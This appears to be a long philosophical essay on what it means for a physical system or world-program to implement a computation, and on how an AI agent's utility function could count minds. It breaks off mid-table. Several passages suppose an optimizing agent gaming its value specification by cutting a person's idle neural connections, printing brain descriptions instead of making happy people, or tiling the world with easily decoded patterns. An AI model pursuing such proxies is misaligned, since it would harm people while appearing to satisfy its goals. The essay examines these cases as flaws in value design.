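Scheutz's objection about grouping is harder to answer. According to Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Scheutz thinks the important restriction is on how we group physical states. The paper strip example supports this view. The strip satisfies every counterfactual, and the problem seems to be that we grouped 101 with the blank strip only because the decoding requires it.

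Scheutz (2001), in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?*, proposes a new definition, but it does not distinguish between bisimilar systems. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match the other's moves step for step, whatever their inner structure. The switch and the strip are bisimilar if we label the states of each A and B, so the new definition would presumably treat them alike. Scheutz accepts that a system's causal complexity can differ from its computational complexity.

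Even natural groupings can give more than one answer. Shagrir describes a gate that outputs more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and something in between otherwise. If 1 means "above 5 volts", the gate computes AND. If 1 means "above 2.5 volts", it computes OR. Another of his gates computes AND under both readings, but two inputs of 3 volts count as two 0s under the first reading and two 1s under the second. A system made of such gates could implement two minds of equal complexity, one seeing a red ball and the other a blue one. Chalmers accepts that one lump of matter can have more than one mind, so he need not count this as a refutation. But a utility function using his criterion has to include a way to find the second mind and add its value.

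### Editing a world-program

Counterfactuals are easier to state for a program than for a rock. "Had the state been different at step 2" means that we stop the program after step 2, change some bits and let it run on. We need the program's text as well as its history to do this. One program might compute each state of a parity machine from the previous one, while another writes out the list A, B, B, A, B. If the list is in the second program's text and not in its memory, the two histories can be identical bit for bit, and no function of the history alone can distinguish them. Dai's design can handle this case, because the designer knows which program each history belongs to and can write U accordingly.

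A harder problem is that a world-program usually takes no input, since there is nothing outside the world to provide it. The pulses that reach the switch come from elsewhere in the program, so a clock can again count as an implementation. The earlier decoding read both the states and the pulses off one clock, so that reading 0 meant "A, with a 1 coming" and reading 2 meant "B, with a 1 coming". To test what would have happened at the start if the state had been B and the input the same, we change the reading from 0 to 2. The clock then moves on to 3, which means A, as the parity machine's rule requires. No reading means "A, with a 0 coming", but adding a dial can supply one. In effect, the parity machine together with its source of pulses is an automaton without input, and a clock with a dial implements every such automaton.

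To exclude the clock, we have to require that the state and the input be separate parts, so that an edit can change one without changing the other. In a world-program, then, even a two-state machine needs the independence condition.

A program need not contain any space, so "distinct regions" needs another meaning. If we count two parts as distinct when they are in different memory cells, the result depends on how someone wrote the program. Suppose one version of a world stores two bits, x and y, in separate cells. Another version stores x in the first cell and, in the second, a bit that is 1 exactly when x and y differ, with its rules adjusted to match. The same things seem to happen in both versions. But in the second version y has no cell of its own, and changing x while leaving y alone means editing both cells. If we apply the criterion strictly, x and y are therefore separate parts only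 in the first version.

We could relax the test and accept any variables that can take all combinations of values, but that would be too permissive. A single dial with four settings labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11 would then have two parts. A compromise would be to divide the state so that each part's next value depends on only a few other parts. Chalmers notes that many automata have local rules of this kind, although he doesn't use locality to define the parts. This criterion would suit worlds like ours, where things mostly affect their neighbours. But it implies that a world where everything affects everything else at every step would have no parts, and so could not contain people.

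We also have to decide which edits count. Some programs keep three copies of every bit and correct any copy that disagrees with the other two, so an edit makes a difference only if it changes at least two copies. Another program might halt whenever it enters an unexpected state. Without edits, it never enters one, so the check is never triggered. But every edit would make the program halt, so the counterfactuals would fail and, on this view, the world would contain nobody. It is hard to believe that a check that is never triggered could have this effect.

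### Branches that never run

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, turns this kind of doubt into an argument. He asks how little a machine could do and still be conscious, if running the right program were enough for consciousness. Suppose that a certain program, running on a certain tape, produces a toothache. He builds his machine as follows:

1. Start with Klara, an ordinary machine that runs the program. It can be clockwork. Its tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for one symbol and an empty trough for the other.
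2. Put the troughs in the order in which the run visits them. If the run returns to a trough, add a second trough at the later place and connect the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same symbol.
3. Replace Klara with an arm that travels along the row, filling some troughs and draining others. The arm makes exactly the changes that Klara would have made on this tape, but it would make them whatever the troughs held.
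4. Give each trough a float, latched at the level the water should have when the arm arrives. Next to it, place a copy of Klara in the state that Klara would have reached by that step, with a block of wood jamming its gears. If the level is wrong, the float moves and pulls out the block with a chain. That copy then takes over, and the arm stops.

Maudlin calls the finished machine Olympia. On the toothache tape, no float moves and all the copies of Klara stand still. But Olympia would respond correctly to any other tape, so it is running the program, unlike the arm alone. If running the program is enough for a toothache, then whether there is pain depends on clockwork that doesn't move.

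Maudlin concludes that three claims cannot all be true: that running the right program is enough for an experience, that an experience requires a nontrivial computation, and that what someone experiences at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time. The third, which he calls the supervenience thesis, implies that adding an inert object makes no difference to the experience. He thinks we should give up the first claim, though running the right program may still be necessary.

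Two simpler variations make the same point. In the first, a thin piece of metal hangs between the gears of each copy of Klara, touching nothing. If the wooden block came out, the gears would now jam on the metal, so the counterfactuals fail and the toothache should disappear. In the second, Olympia runs again and again while the chains rust, until one day they are so weak that they would snap if anything pulled them. Nothing else happens that day, but from then on there should be no toothache.

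Someone might reply that the physical activity does change, because what would have happened has changed. Maudlin answers with a pinball machine. If we remove some pins that the ball never comes near, the ball still follows the same path for the same reasons, even though removing them changes where it would have gone on a different launch. Hardcastle replies in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin has misunderstood the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations, and that a computational theory of consciousness is still possible. The distinction helps only if we can say what makes something an actual computation without referring to the unused parts of the algorithm.

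One can also reject the supervenience thesis. Some abilities clearly depend on what would have happened with a different input. A machine that recognizes the sentences of a language must be disposed to reject other strings, and going through the right states on one sentence does not show that it is. Bishop accepts that this may be true of recognition but denies that it is true of experience. Maudlin objects even in the case of intelligence. He says that if intelligence depends on running a program, then moving the pieces of metal a few centimetres would change whether Olympia solved a problem intelligently or stupidly, even though everything it did stayed the same.

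Chalmers suggested a uniform mechanism for other reasons, but it might also exclude Olympia, since the arm makes the transitions on one tape and a copy of Klara makes them on others. He doesn't use it for this purpose, and says in a footnote that Maudlin's argument needs a separate, detailed treatment. Klein (2019) connects Maudlin's argument with arguments that any sufficiently complex object implements a computation. The two problems favor opposite answers about whether implementation should depend on counterfactuals, because this dependence excludes Putnam's rock but also lets idle machinery determine who is in pain.

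Excluding Olympia would not settle the matter, because we can also start with an ordinary program and delete parts of it, as Tomasik does. On the chosen input, his pruned program R″ performs the same operations in the same order as the original program R. If implementation requires all the counterfactuals, R is conscious and R″ is not.

How much the pruning takes away depends on how someone wrote R. Here are three ways to write the parity machine, each pruned to the run on 1, 0, 1, 1:

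| What the program does with each pulse | After pruning | What it still responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the pulse to the state (A = 0, B = 1) and keeps the remainder after dividing by 2 | Unchanged, since there are no branches to delete | State and pulse |
| Flips the state if the pulse is 1, otherwise leaves it alone | Flip, leave, flip, flip | State only |
| Finds the state and pulse among four cases and writes the result | Write B, write B, write A, write B | Nothing |

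Suppose we change the state from B to A after the first pulse. The pruned program that flips the state then goes to B, A, B, as a parity machine should on the remaining pulses. The pruned program that writes the state has become a recording, so it goes to A, B, A regardless of the change.

This bears on Bishop's robot, whose unused branches he deletes one at a time. If no single deletion can affect experience, then a mind written entirely as separate cases would still have experiences after the deletions had reduced it to a recording. Someone who wants to accept the pruned switch but reject the recording can point out that the switch still computes each state from the one before.

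### Recordings and replays

A replay can mean running the same program again on the same inputs. That is a second complete run, and nobody in this dispute has a special reason to discount it. Playing back stored states is different, and the verdict depends on what implementation requires:

| Process | All the counterfactuals | Each state produced from the last | The right sequence of states |
|---|---|---|---|
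| Working switch | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Pruned switch that still flips | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
| Recording with idle switches ready to take over | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
| Plain recording | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |

If all the counterfactuals are necessary for experience, playing a recording of someone's drowning harms nobody. But an agent could then eliminate suffering without changing any of the brain's activity, by predicting which connections in a person's brain will stay idle for the next hour and cutting them. The person would scream as before, but the utility function would count no pain. In a similar case from Maudlin, researchers scan a brain twice and find every neuron firing in the same way both times. If someone cut an unused connection between the scans, a computationalist has to accept that the person was conscious only during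 the first.

An agent that wanted more happy lives could do something similar with recordings. It could play a million of them and connect them all to one idle machine, which would take over from any recording that received an unexpected input. Each recording would then satisfy the counterfactuals, at least if we consider them one at a time, and the agent would need only one machine. The requirement was supposed to exclude imitations that are easy to produce, but these recordings would meet it and count as valuable.

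If the right sequence of states is enough, playing the recording of the drowning is as bad as the drowning, and the agent can create happy lives without the idle machine. The mailing-list post *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind* notes that in 1988 Bruno Marchal independently arrived at the movie-graph argument, which is related to Maudlin's.

The remaining option, that each state must produce the next, is close to Maudlin's own conclusion. He thinks the counterfactual relations in a program have to rest directly on the system's physical activity. Cutting idle connections or playing recordings would then achieve nothing. He also discusses a thought experiment by Arnold Zuboff, in which someone disconnects a brain's neurons, scatters them across the universe and gives each a cartridge that stimulates it at the right moments. Every neuron fires when it should, but none affects another, so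 on this view there is no experience.

"Produced from the last" is difficult to define exactly. We might keep the operations that the program actually performed, change one of the values and perform the same operations again. R and R″ would then always get the same verdict, because they perform the same operations. But the parity machine that works by separate cases would count as a recording even before pruning. With its operations fixed, it only writes B, B, A, B, although it actually responds to pulses by selecting what to write. We could count the selection of a branch as one way for a state to produce the next. But then the unselected branches seem to matter again, because a program with only one branch left makes no selection.

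### What could settle it

Experiments on the machines cannot settle which of these views is right. R and R″ give the same answers on the run in question, including any answers about what they feel, and a brain scan would show the same firing whether or not someone had cut an idle connection.

Maudlin points out that people often defend the idea of a conscious computer by imagining a brain in which silicon parts replace the neurons one at a time, and asking how it could matter what carries the signals. This argument assumes that experience depends on the pattern of activity. Anyone who thinks that an idle part, such as an untouched piece of metal, can end a toothache has given up that assumption and needs another reason to believe in conscious computers. They also need to explain how idle parts affect experience. Mallah (2014) defines a run as a pass through the appropriate states while the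 system is implementing the computation, and acknowledges that the counterfactual requirement has counterintuitive consequences. The definition makes the dependence on idle parts explicit but does not explain it.

An agent that assigns a probability to each view still has an incentive to cut connections. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that all the counterfactuals are necessary and a 70% chance that idle parts are irrelevant, and that an hour of suffering has a value of −50 under both views. Cutting the idle connections raises the expected value from −50 to 0.7 × (−50) = −35, so the agent will make the cuts whenever doing so sacrifices less than 15 units of value. Its designer could prevent this by giving the counterfactual requirement zero weight, but someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the cuts would end the pain has no obvious reason to prevent them.

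## The view that simple decodings count for more

The table that turns a clock into a parity machine gets longer with every step of the run, while the switch needs the same short decoding however long it runs. So we could accept every decoding and give it less weight the more bits it takes to state, instead of looking for the right causal structure. The clock would still count as a parity machine, but with almost no weight.

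### Counting the bits

Tomasik's formula, which we rearranged earlier to get m(c, P), can do this. Its original form, with c(p, i) for the computation that a physical system p runs under interpretation i, is

value of p = Σ V(c(p, i)) · w(p, i, c(p, i)), summed over all interpretations i.

The weights w for a given system add up to 1. Tomasik suggests making each one proportional to 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that takes a complete description of the system and outputs the matching description of the computation at every step. He would also let w depend on other things, such as reliability and counterfactuals.

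For a world-program, the description is its execution history, W, and h is the history of the computation we are looking for. K(h) is the Kolmogorov complexity of h, and K(h | W) is the length of the shortest program that outputs h when it can read W.

Suppose the parity machine receives 1,000 random inputs. At each step its state either changes or stays the same, so there are 2^1000 possible runs. A decoder for the clock has to specify one of them, which takes about 1,000 bits. A cleverer table won't help much, because fewer than one run in a thousand has a description more than 10 bits shorter than that.

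Suppose another world-program contains a working switch, and it takes 200 bits to say where the switch is and which position means A. The switch gets a weight of 2^−200 and the clock gets 2^−1000, so the switch counts more than 10^240 times as much. With 2,000 inputs, the clock's weight falls to 2^−2000, while the switch's stays at 2^−200.

Short runs reverse the result. For a run of four inputs, the clock's table takes about 4 bits, while finding the switch still takes 200. Tomasik also warns that weighting by length strongly favours computations that run for only a few steps.

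Simplicity can also help settle what a mind's states mean. In one of Tomasik's examples, an agent takes an action three times, receives the reward signals 0011, 0110 and 0111, and keeps taking the action. Then it receives 1111, 1011 and 1000, and stops. If a leading 1 marks a negative number, as it does in many computers, the agent stopped because the rewards had turned into punishments. If all six numbers are positive, the last three are the largest, and we need another rule to explain why the agent stopped. The first reading is simpler, so it gets more weight, but the second still gets some. A world full of punishment therefore also counts slightly as a world full of reward.

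### Gliders, bit strings and observers

Kosoy reaches a similar weighting by a different route. The starting point is an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off and that all update together by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. The agent wants there to be gliders in the part of the grid that it can influence, and cares less about later ones. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* then frees the agent from the assumption that it lives in the Game of Life:

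1. Allow every possible history of the grid, including those that break the rules.
2. Choose a one-to-one code, f, between these histories and infinite sequences of bits.
3. To score a sequence, convert it back into a grid history. Count the gliders among the cells that obey the rules, and subtract a penalty for the cells that don't.
4. Take the average score over all sequences, weighted by the universal prior.

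Decodings enter this recipe only through the prior. Suppose a 500-bit program generates our universe, in which someone's computer is running the Game of Life, and another 200 bits are enough to find the computer's memory and copy out the grid. Together these make a 700-bit program that outputs the grid's history. Its weight is 2^−700, the product of 2^−500 for the universe and 2^−200 for the decoding. The agent therefore cares about the gliders on that computer, and it would care less if they took more bits to extract.

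*A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, the 2011 post, replaces the gliders with a single string, whose probability under the universal prior the agent tries to raise. The utility function can also compare strings. If A describes a paperclip, B describes a staple and P is the prior, an agent that minimises |P(A) − P(B)| tries to make the two strings equally probable. One reader doubted that short programs could find such strings, and proposed testing this by running a computer built inside the Game of Life for a while and then trying to read its memory from the raw data. This would be hard, but the weighting depends on the decoder's length, not on how hard it is to discover, and someone who knew how the computer worked could probably write a short one.

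The third proposal concerns observers. *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005) combines the universal prior, also called the universal distribution, with the "absolute self selection assumption", under which you reason as if you were a random draw from all moments of experience. The combination is usually called UDASSA. *Summary of UDASSA*, which acknowledges ideas of Dai, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Tegmark, treats conscious beings as patterns of information. A pattern's weight is the probability that a universal machine, which can run any program, would output it when given a random program. A program can output an observer by generating a universe and then picking the observer out. If a second observer in the same universe takes 20 more bits to pick out, this route gives the second about a millionth of the first one's weight. Picking out a mind that someone reads into a rock takes a very long program, so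 the rock adds almost nothing to that mind's weight.

UDASSA is about what you should expect to experience, and concluding that observers with less weight matter less requires a further step. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, considers the theory flawed and worries that someone will program it into an AI, which could then never accept that anything uncomputable exists, whatever it observed. An agent whose hypotheses are all programs would still have this limit if it weighted decodings differently.

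### Decoders that ignore the world

Nothing so far requires a decoder to make any use of the world it reads. As a result, every computation has a minimum weight in every world:

1. Let q be the shortest program that outputs the history h from nothing. Its length is K(h).
2. Build a decoder that discards whatever world it receives and then runs q. The instruction to discard the world takes some fixed number of bits, k, so the decoder is K(h) + k bits long.
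3. This decoder outputs h from any world W. So h has a weight of at least 2^−(K(h) + k) in W, or roughly 2^−K(h).

This applies even to an empty world. It also explains the clock, because the 1,000-bit table already contained the whole run and the decoder didn't need the clock.

If a person lives in a universe with simple laws, the minimum degree to which any world contains them can be much higher than the length of their history suggests. If a 500-bit program generates the universe and another 200 bits pick out the person's life, then about 700 bits are enough to output that life from nothing. Every other world therefore contains the person to a degree of at least about 2^−700, compared with about 2^−200 for their own universe.

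Often this does no harm. If V is bounded above and below, the decoders that ignore the world add the same finite amount to the value of every world, and that amount cancels out when the agent compares worlds. It may not cancel when utility isn't a sum. For the agent that balances paperclips and staples, if K(A) is 1,000 bits and K(B) is 1,010, the minimum for A is about a thousand times the minimum for B. The agent then has a reason to make extra staples because staples take ten more bits to describe.

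Decoders that read a little from the world and compute the rest are a bigger problem. Suppose a disk holds the complete program for a mind, with all its inputs, and nobody ever runs it. A decoder can find the file and run it. If finding the file takes 200 bits, and the instruction to run it takes 20, the mind has a weight of 2^−220. The same mind running on a computer that takes 200 bits to find and read has a weight of 2^−200, about a million times as much. But an agent could make up the difference by putting the file somewhere that takes only 180 bits to find. It could then fill the world with such files and save the computation needed to run them.

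### Comparing two lengths

One repair is to count only what the world contributes. If the shortest program for h is much shorter when it can read W, then W contains much of the information in h. The saving is K(h) − K(h | W), and a decoder that ignores the world saves nothing. Here it is for several worlds and a run of 1,000 steps, leaving out small constants:

| World | K(h) | K(h given W) | Saving |
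|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, random inputs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Switch, random inputs | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| List of the random inputs, no switch | 1,000 | 220 | 780 |
| Switch, every input 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The first two rows give the results we wanted. In the third, nothing in the world flips, but a decoder can find the list and count the 1s itself, which I have assumed takes 20 extra bits. In the fourth, the switch works perfectly but gets no credit, because printing "ABAB…" takes fewer bits than finding the switch. If the same were true of minds, a person with a predictable life would count for less than someone whose life contained more noise.

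The fourth row goes wrong because h is only one run. Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, compares decodings of the whole machine. For him, an interpretation maps the states of the physical system to the states of the abstract machine, and the machine's inputs to interventions in the system. Together, these mappings must make the machine's counterfactuals true of the system. Of the interpretations that meet this requirement, those with lower Kolmogorov complexity are better. The switch now does well even if every actual input is 1, because it would have responded to a 0. The clock fails, as it did for Chalmers.

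Millhouse also adjusts for the complexity of the machine. In the later *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations*, he explains that the criterion uses the decoding's length relative to K(M), where M is the machine, and admits that he had been vague about what K(M) is. The adjustment makes sense, because a decoding that does all the machine's computation must contain the machine's rules, and so should be about as long as K(M) or longer. If a decoding is much shorter than K(M), the rules must come from the system. Implementation comes in degrees on this view, as m(c, P) allows.

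Real computers seem to pose a problem for any such criterion. David Joslin objects that virtual memory keeps moving a program's data around, so a mapping from the hardware to the program seems very complicated. Millhouse thinks Joslin overstates the complexity. One reason to agree is that the computer records where the data went, and a short decoder can use that record. Joslin also imagines a harmless virus that calculates digits of π, running for a few steps on one computer and then moving to the next with the digits so far. Millhouse accepts that the virus is computing on each computer, and observes that hardly anyone has asked what makes it one computation throughout.

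The paper strip from the last section is harder to exclude. It records every pulse, so it satisfies the counterfactuals, and the rule "count the 1s" is short. For a complicated mind, the rule would be as long as the mind's program, perhaps millions of bits, so the strip would count for little. But suppose the program's text is lying next to the strip. A decoder can then find both and run the program on the strip's record. If the inputs had been different, the strip would have recorded them, and the decoder would have output the right states. The decoding is short, the counterfactuals hold, and K(M) is large, so the strip and the text seem to implement the mind, although neither does anything except keep a record.

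### Limiting the decoder's effort

In that example, the decoder does all the computation. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, discusses the same fault in an argument related to those about Putnam's rock and Searle's wall. In that argument, we can interpret a waterfall as running a chess program if we choose suitable labels for its starting and final states.

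Aaronson argues that to choose a chess move using the waterfall, we would need an efficient procedure that turns a chess position into a starting state, and another that reads a good move from the final state. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such procedure would solve the chess problem itself. He conjectures that for any chess program that can consult the waterfall, an equally good program exists that uses about the same time and memory without consulting it. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing, and this doesn't depend on any observer's opinion.

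Computer scientists faced this difficulty when they defined the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve efficiently, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Every problem in P would count as hardest if the only requirement were that a device answering it instantly would let us solve all the others efficiently, because an algorithm can ignore the device and solve them efficiently without it. The usual remedy is to allow the algorithm very little working memory, roughly log n bits for an input of n bits. Aaronson concludes more generally that two computations are equivalent in an interesting sense only if we can translate between them with methods too weak to perform either one.

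With this limit, the file on the disk and the text beside the strip no longer count, because the decoder cannot run them. The limit also lowers the minimum weight that every world shares. The 700-bit program that generates a universe and picks out a life needs far too much computing for a limited decoder to run. The decoder can still copy out a stored table, which takes almost no computing, so a history n bits long keeps a weight of at least about 2^−n. The minimum stays the same for 1,000 random steps of the parity machine, but for a life that takes 10^15 bits to write out in full, it could fall from 2^−700 to about 2^(−10^15).

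The right limit depends on the computation. Checking whether a list has an odd number of 1s takes one bit of memory, so a decoder with log n bits can still read the parity machine into the strip. We could instead limit the decoder to looking at 50 bits of the world at each moment. It could then read the switch, and also the device that stores the running total, since the last digit shows whether the total is odd. It couldn't read a strip with 51 or more pulses, because the answer depends on every pulse. A mind has far more parts than a switch, so a decoder for minds would need a looser limit, which someone would have to choose.

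Aaronson's complexity classes can't supply the numerical limit, because they describe how effort grows with the size of a problem, and Dai's agent has to judge single histories of a fixed size. Aaronson faces the same difficulty with ordinary chess. Perfect play might take 10^60 steps, but because that number is fixed, the problem is easy by the formal definition. He replies that the growth rate is usually a good guide anyway. That may be enough for classifying problems, but an agent that can design its own minds could design them to fall just inside the limit.

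A limit on decoding effort also doesn't exclude recordings. The states of a toothache are as easy to read off a film as off a brain, so to exclude films we would still need a condition about causes or counterfactuals. The limit may also exclude too much, since a mind running in encrypted form would not count if decrypting it took too long.

### Simple computations everywhere

A very simple machine goes from its first state to its second on any input and then stops. Tomasik observes that every process implements this machine, because we can call everything before some moment the first state and everything after it the second. This decoding takes very few bits to specify, and it would also pass a test of counterfactuals.

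If this decoding takes 10 bits and V gives the machine a millionth of the value of a human life, the machine contributes 10^−6 × 2^−10, or about 10^−9. A human life that takes 200 bits to find contributes 2^−200, or about 6 × 10^−61. The trivial machine therefore matters about 10^51 times as much as the person. To reverse this, V would have to give the machine less than 2^−190 of the value of a life.

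Tomasik considers that V may be small enough to offset the extra weight of simple computations, or that these computations may really dominate, in which case suffering in fundamental physics could outweigh everything that happens to animals. Another option, which most people would try first, is to set V to zero for anything too simple to be a mind. But minds that are easier to decode would still get more weight than other minds. If an insect's mind takes ten fewer bits to decode than a person's, each insect gets about a thousand times the weight of a person, before accounting for V.

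Millhouse's adjustment pushes the other way, by judging the length of a decoding against the complexity of the machine. Tomasik tries something similar with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Treat the computation c and the interpretation i as a hypothesis about what produced the system p:

P(c, i | p) ∝ P(p | c, i) · P(c, i).

The last factor favours simple computations, while the one before it favours detailed ones, which predict more about what the system does. The longer the system runs, the more the detailed predictions count, so together the factors eventually favour the system's complete laws of physics over computations of intermediate detail, where one might hope to find minds. As Tomasik says, this is a reasonable answer to what the system computes, but it doesn't help us find people. For a world-program, the factors would eventually favour the program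 we started with.

### Simple in which language?

The length of a program depends on the language. If we can write a translator from one language into another in 300 bits, switching between them adds at most 300 bits to the length of any shortest program, so theorists often ignore the choice of language. But here 300 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^300, or about 10^90. We could also invent a language in which one short instruction stands for the clock's 1,000-bit table, and the clock would then be a better parity machine than the switch.

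Such languages are perverse, and Aaronson illustrates why we avoid them. He imagines a programming language that has no multiplication, only a built-in function that turns x and y into 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A normal person would change languages, or use the function to define multiplication and then forget about it. He thinks it is a real puzzle why only some concepts fit the world, and that studying language alone won't solve it. The perverse language for the clock helps with only one table, and a longer run needs a new one.

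The same issue comes up in the comments on *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*. A commenter objected that if the code f has to identify gliders in physics, then most of the work lies in defining f. Kosoy replied that the programs in the prior do the extracting, so f doesn't have to find anything. Since f is one-to-one, it can't create or lose information, and replacing it with another code changes the weights by a factor of at most about 2^K, where K is the complexity of translating between the two codes. Kosoy's sequel, *The Role of Physics in UDT* (Squark 2015), covers how the agent can approximate its calculation once it has discovered a theory of physics.

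The commenter then described how a bad f could control the agent. Given any silly rule for what the agent should do when it sees certain data, someone could design f so that the grid histories in which following the rule is a good idea have simple codes and the others have complicated ones. The agent would then almost always follow the rule, and f need not be much longer than the rule. Kosoy accepted this but pointed out that a perverse universal machine would do as much damage.

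That is true, but it casts doubt on the choice of machine rather than justifying the choice of f. As the commenter had already said, a factor of 2^K is tolerable in prediction because it leads to at most about K mistakes before the evidence corrects it. But no evidence corrects a utility function. Kosoy suggests elsewhere in the discussion that only the product of the utility function and the prior is meaningful, so choosing a different machine amounts to choosing different values. I think this is the most defensible position, but it means giving up on simplicity as an objective criterion, because somebody has to choose the machine, just as somebody had to choose the reading in Searle's account.

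Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, thinks people make this kind of choice all the time without trouble. He borrows an example from Gottlob Frege: a pile of playing cards is fifty-two if we are counting cards and one if we are counting packs. We know from the conversation which to count, and after that the answer isn't trivial. He lists Millhouse's criterion and a recent one by Anderson and Piccinini among many attempts to restrict what counts as implementing a computation, none of which has clearly won. Dai's agent has no conversation to rely on, so its designer would have to supply the context in advance, for worlds the designer has never thought about.

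Even with the language fixed, it is unclear why someone's suffering should matter less because they take more bits to find. One argument is that there are infinitely many decodings, so the weights have to shrink for the total to be finite. This shows that the weights must eventually fall, but not that each extra bit should halve them. Kosoy adds that without some penalty, minds that form by chance in random matter would dominate the total. Another commenter agrees that we need a penalty but sees no strong argument for this one. The commenter suggests that complexity may only limit how much a finite being is able to care about something, which leaves open how much it should care.

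### What an optimizer would build

The 2011 post warned that its agent would cover the world with paperclip patterns, because each copy adds weight. Suppose the string could be in any of 2^200 places, each with a 200-bit address. One copy has a weight of 2^−200. If the agent fills a quarter of the places, the copies have a total weight of a quarter, and no other project could achieve nearly as much.

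The post also describes a case in which well-meaning people work out which descriptions of a brain correspond to happiness and tell their AI to make those descriptions more probable. According to the post, this could work and might be better than an AI with no concern for people, but we would still lose many of the things we value. The AI would have no reason to make happy people if it could print the descriptions instead.

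Limiting the decoder's effort doesn't help, because printed descriptions are easy to read. Millhouse's counterfactuals do help, because a printed page doesn't respond to anything, so the agent would have to build working minds. But the agent would still care a great deal about how easy those minds were to decode. Suppose one mind runs on a computer with its memory laid out in a plain order, and decoding it takes 50 bits fewer than decoding a human brain. That mind gets 2^50 (about 10^15) times the weight. Even if V rates its life as barely worth living, at a thousandth of the value of a good human life, the agent will prefer that life to a trillion good human lives, provided that each of those adds its own small weight to the sum.

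## The view that a world runs the computations it depends on

The criteria so far depend on reading a world's states as the states of a computation, so each needs a way to exclude readings that supply the whole computation themselves. In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a theory based instead on whether the world would look different if the computation had a different result. If the machine's run on 1, 0, 1, 1 ended in A instead of B, the parity switch would be up instead of down, but the clock would still read 4.

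A computation can't have a different result, any more than 7 × 9 could be 42. But an agent that hasn't worked out the result can consider each possibility and ask what its beliefs imply about the world in each case. The theory, called infra-Bayesian physicalism, uses this to give meaning to the question of whether the world would differ if the result did. The answer then depends on what the agent doesn't know, which is awkward if the answer is supposed to determine whether somebody is suffering.

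### An agent that looks for itself

Kosoy and Appel wanted to describe agents that treat themselves as part of the world. A standard learning agent has hypotheses about its own observations, so it can use a theory of physics only with extra rules that translate physical states into observations, such as camera pixels. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gives Filan the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera. In terms of pixels, "physics changes when every pixel is black" is only slightly more complicated than "physics stays the same", so the AI takes it seriously. A physicist would dismiss it, because nothing in physics makes that camera special.

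Kosoy and Appel's agent has hypotheses about the world as a whole, and it finds itself by looking for its own program. To check whether a hypothesis implies that it will see a red room, the agent supposes first that its program outputs "raise the left hand" when given a red room as input, and then that it outputs "raise the right hand". If the hypothesis describes a different world in each case, the world runs the program on that input, so the agent should expect to see a red room. The same test works for any other program, including one that represents someone in pain.

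### Results, states and sets of beliefs

The exact version of the test needs four things:

- Γ (gamma) is a set whose elements each give a result for every program under consideration. With two programs that each output 0 or 1, Γ has four elements: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one is correct, but the agent may not know which.
- Φ (phi) is a set of physical states, where one state can be a complete history of the world. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one hypothesis can describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms of quantum fields.
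- Θ (theta) is a hypothesis, which connects results with physical states. It is a set of weightings on pairs (γ, φ), where γ is an element of Γ and φ is an element of Φ.
- α (alpha) is a subset of Γ. It contains the elements that are compatible with the physical facts.

The set α records which computations the world runs. If every element of α gives 63 as the result of 7 × 9, the world runs that multiplication. If one element gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing in the world can depend on the answer. As Marcus Ogren explains in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), this would mean that nobody ever worked out 7 × 9 or arranged 63 things in a 7 by 9 grid. A world can also depend on only part of a result. If a program can output 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the world depends only on whether the output is even, α might be {0, 2}.

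Kosoy and Appel use a set of probability distributions for Θ, rather than the single one most theories of choice would use, because an agent that is part of the world can't have a complete description of the world among its hypotheses. The set expresses Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The agent judges each policy by its highest expected loss over the set, where loss is a non-negative number that measures how bad an outcome is.

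The members of the set are called contributions. A contribution is like a probability distribution, except that its weights can add up to less than 1. This is useful because the test sometimes discards weight. If a contribution belongs to Θ, so does every contribution with smaller weights. Θ also contains every mixture of two of its members.

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform turns beliefs about pairs (γ, φ) into beliefs about triples (γ, α, φ), and so into beliefs about which computations the world runs. A contribution ω on triples belongs to the transform of Θ if it meets two conditions:

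1. It gives weight to a triple only if γ is in α. The correct results have to be compatible with the physical facts.
2. Take any map s from Γ to Γ. In every triple, replace γ with s(γ), and leave α and φ alone. Discard the weight of any triple in which s(γ) is not in α. Then drop α from the triples that remain. The contribution on pairs that this leaves must belong to Θ.

In symbols, the second condition is that pr χ (s × id)∗ ω ∈ Θ for every s: Γ → Γ, where (s × id)∗ makes the replacement, χ discards weight, and pr drops α.

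If the physical facts leave all of α open, swapping one element of α for another should not produce something the hypothesis excludes. If a swap does produce something excluded, the facts rule out more than α suggests.

### A computation with two results

Suppose that there is only one computation and its result is either 0 or 1, so Γ = {0, 1}. The computation runs if α is {0} or {1}, and it doesn't run if α is {0, 1}. We can apply the transform to three hypotheses:

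- In the lamp world, a lamp is off if the result is 0 and on if it is 1. Θ contains every contribution that gives weight only to (0, off) and (1, on).
- In the bare world, there is one physical state, φ, whatever the result. Θ contains every contribution on (0, φ) and (1, φ).
- The third hypothesis is about the bare world too, but the agent is already certain that the result is 0. Θ contains only contributions on (0, φ).

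There are four maps from {0, 1} to itself: one changes nothing, one swaps the results, one sends both to 0 and one sends both to 1. Each of them either leaves a result of 0 alone or changes it to 1, so for triples in which the result is 0 we have two things to check:

| Hypothesis | Triple | Result left at 0 | Result changed to 1 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
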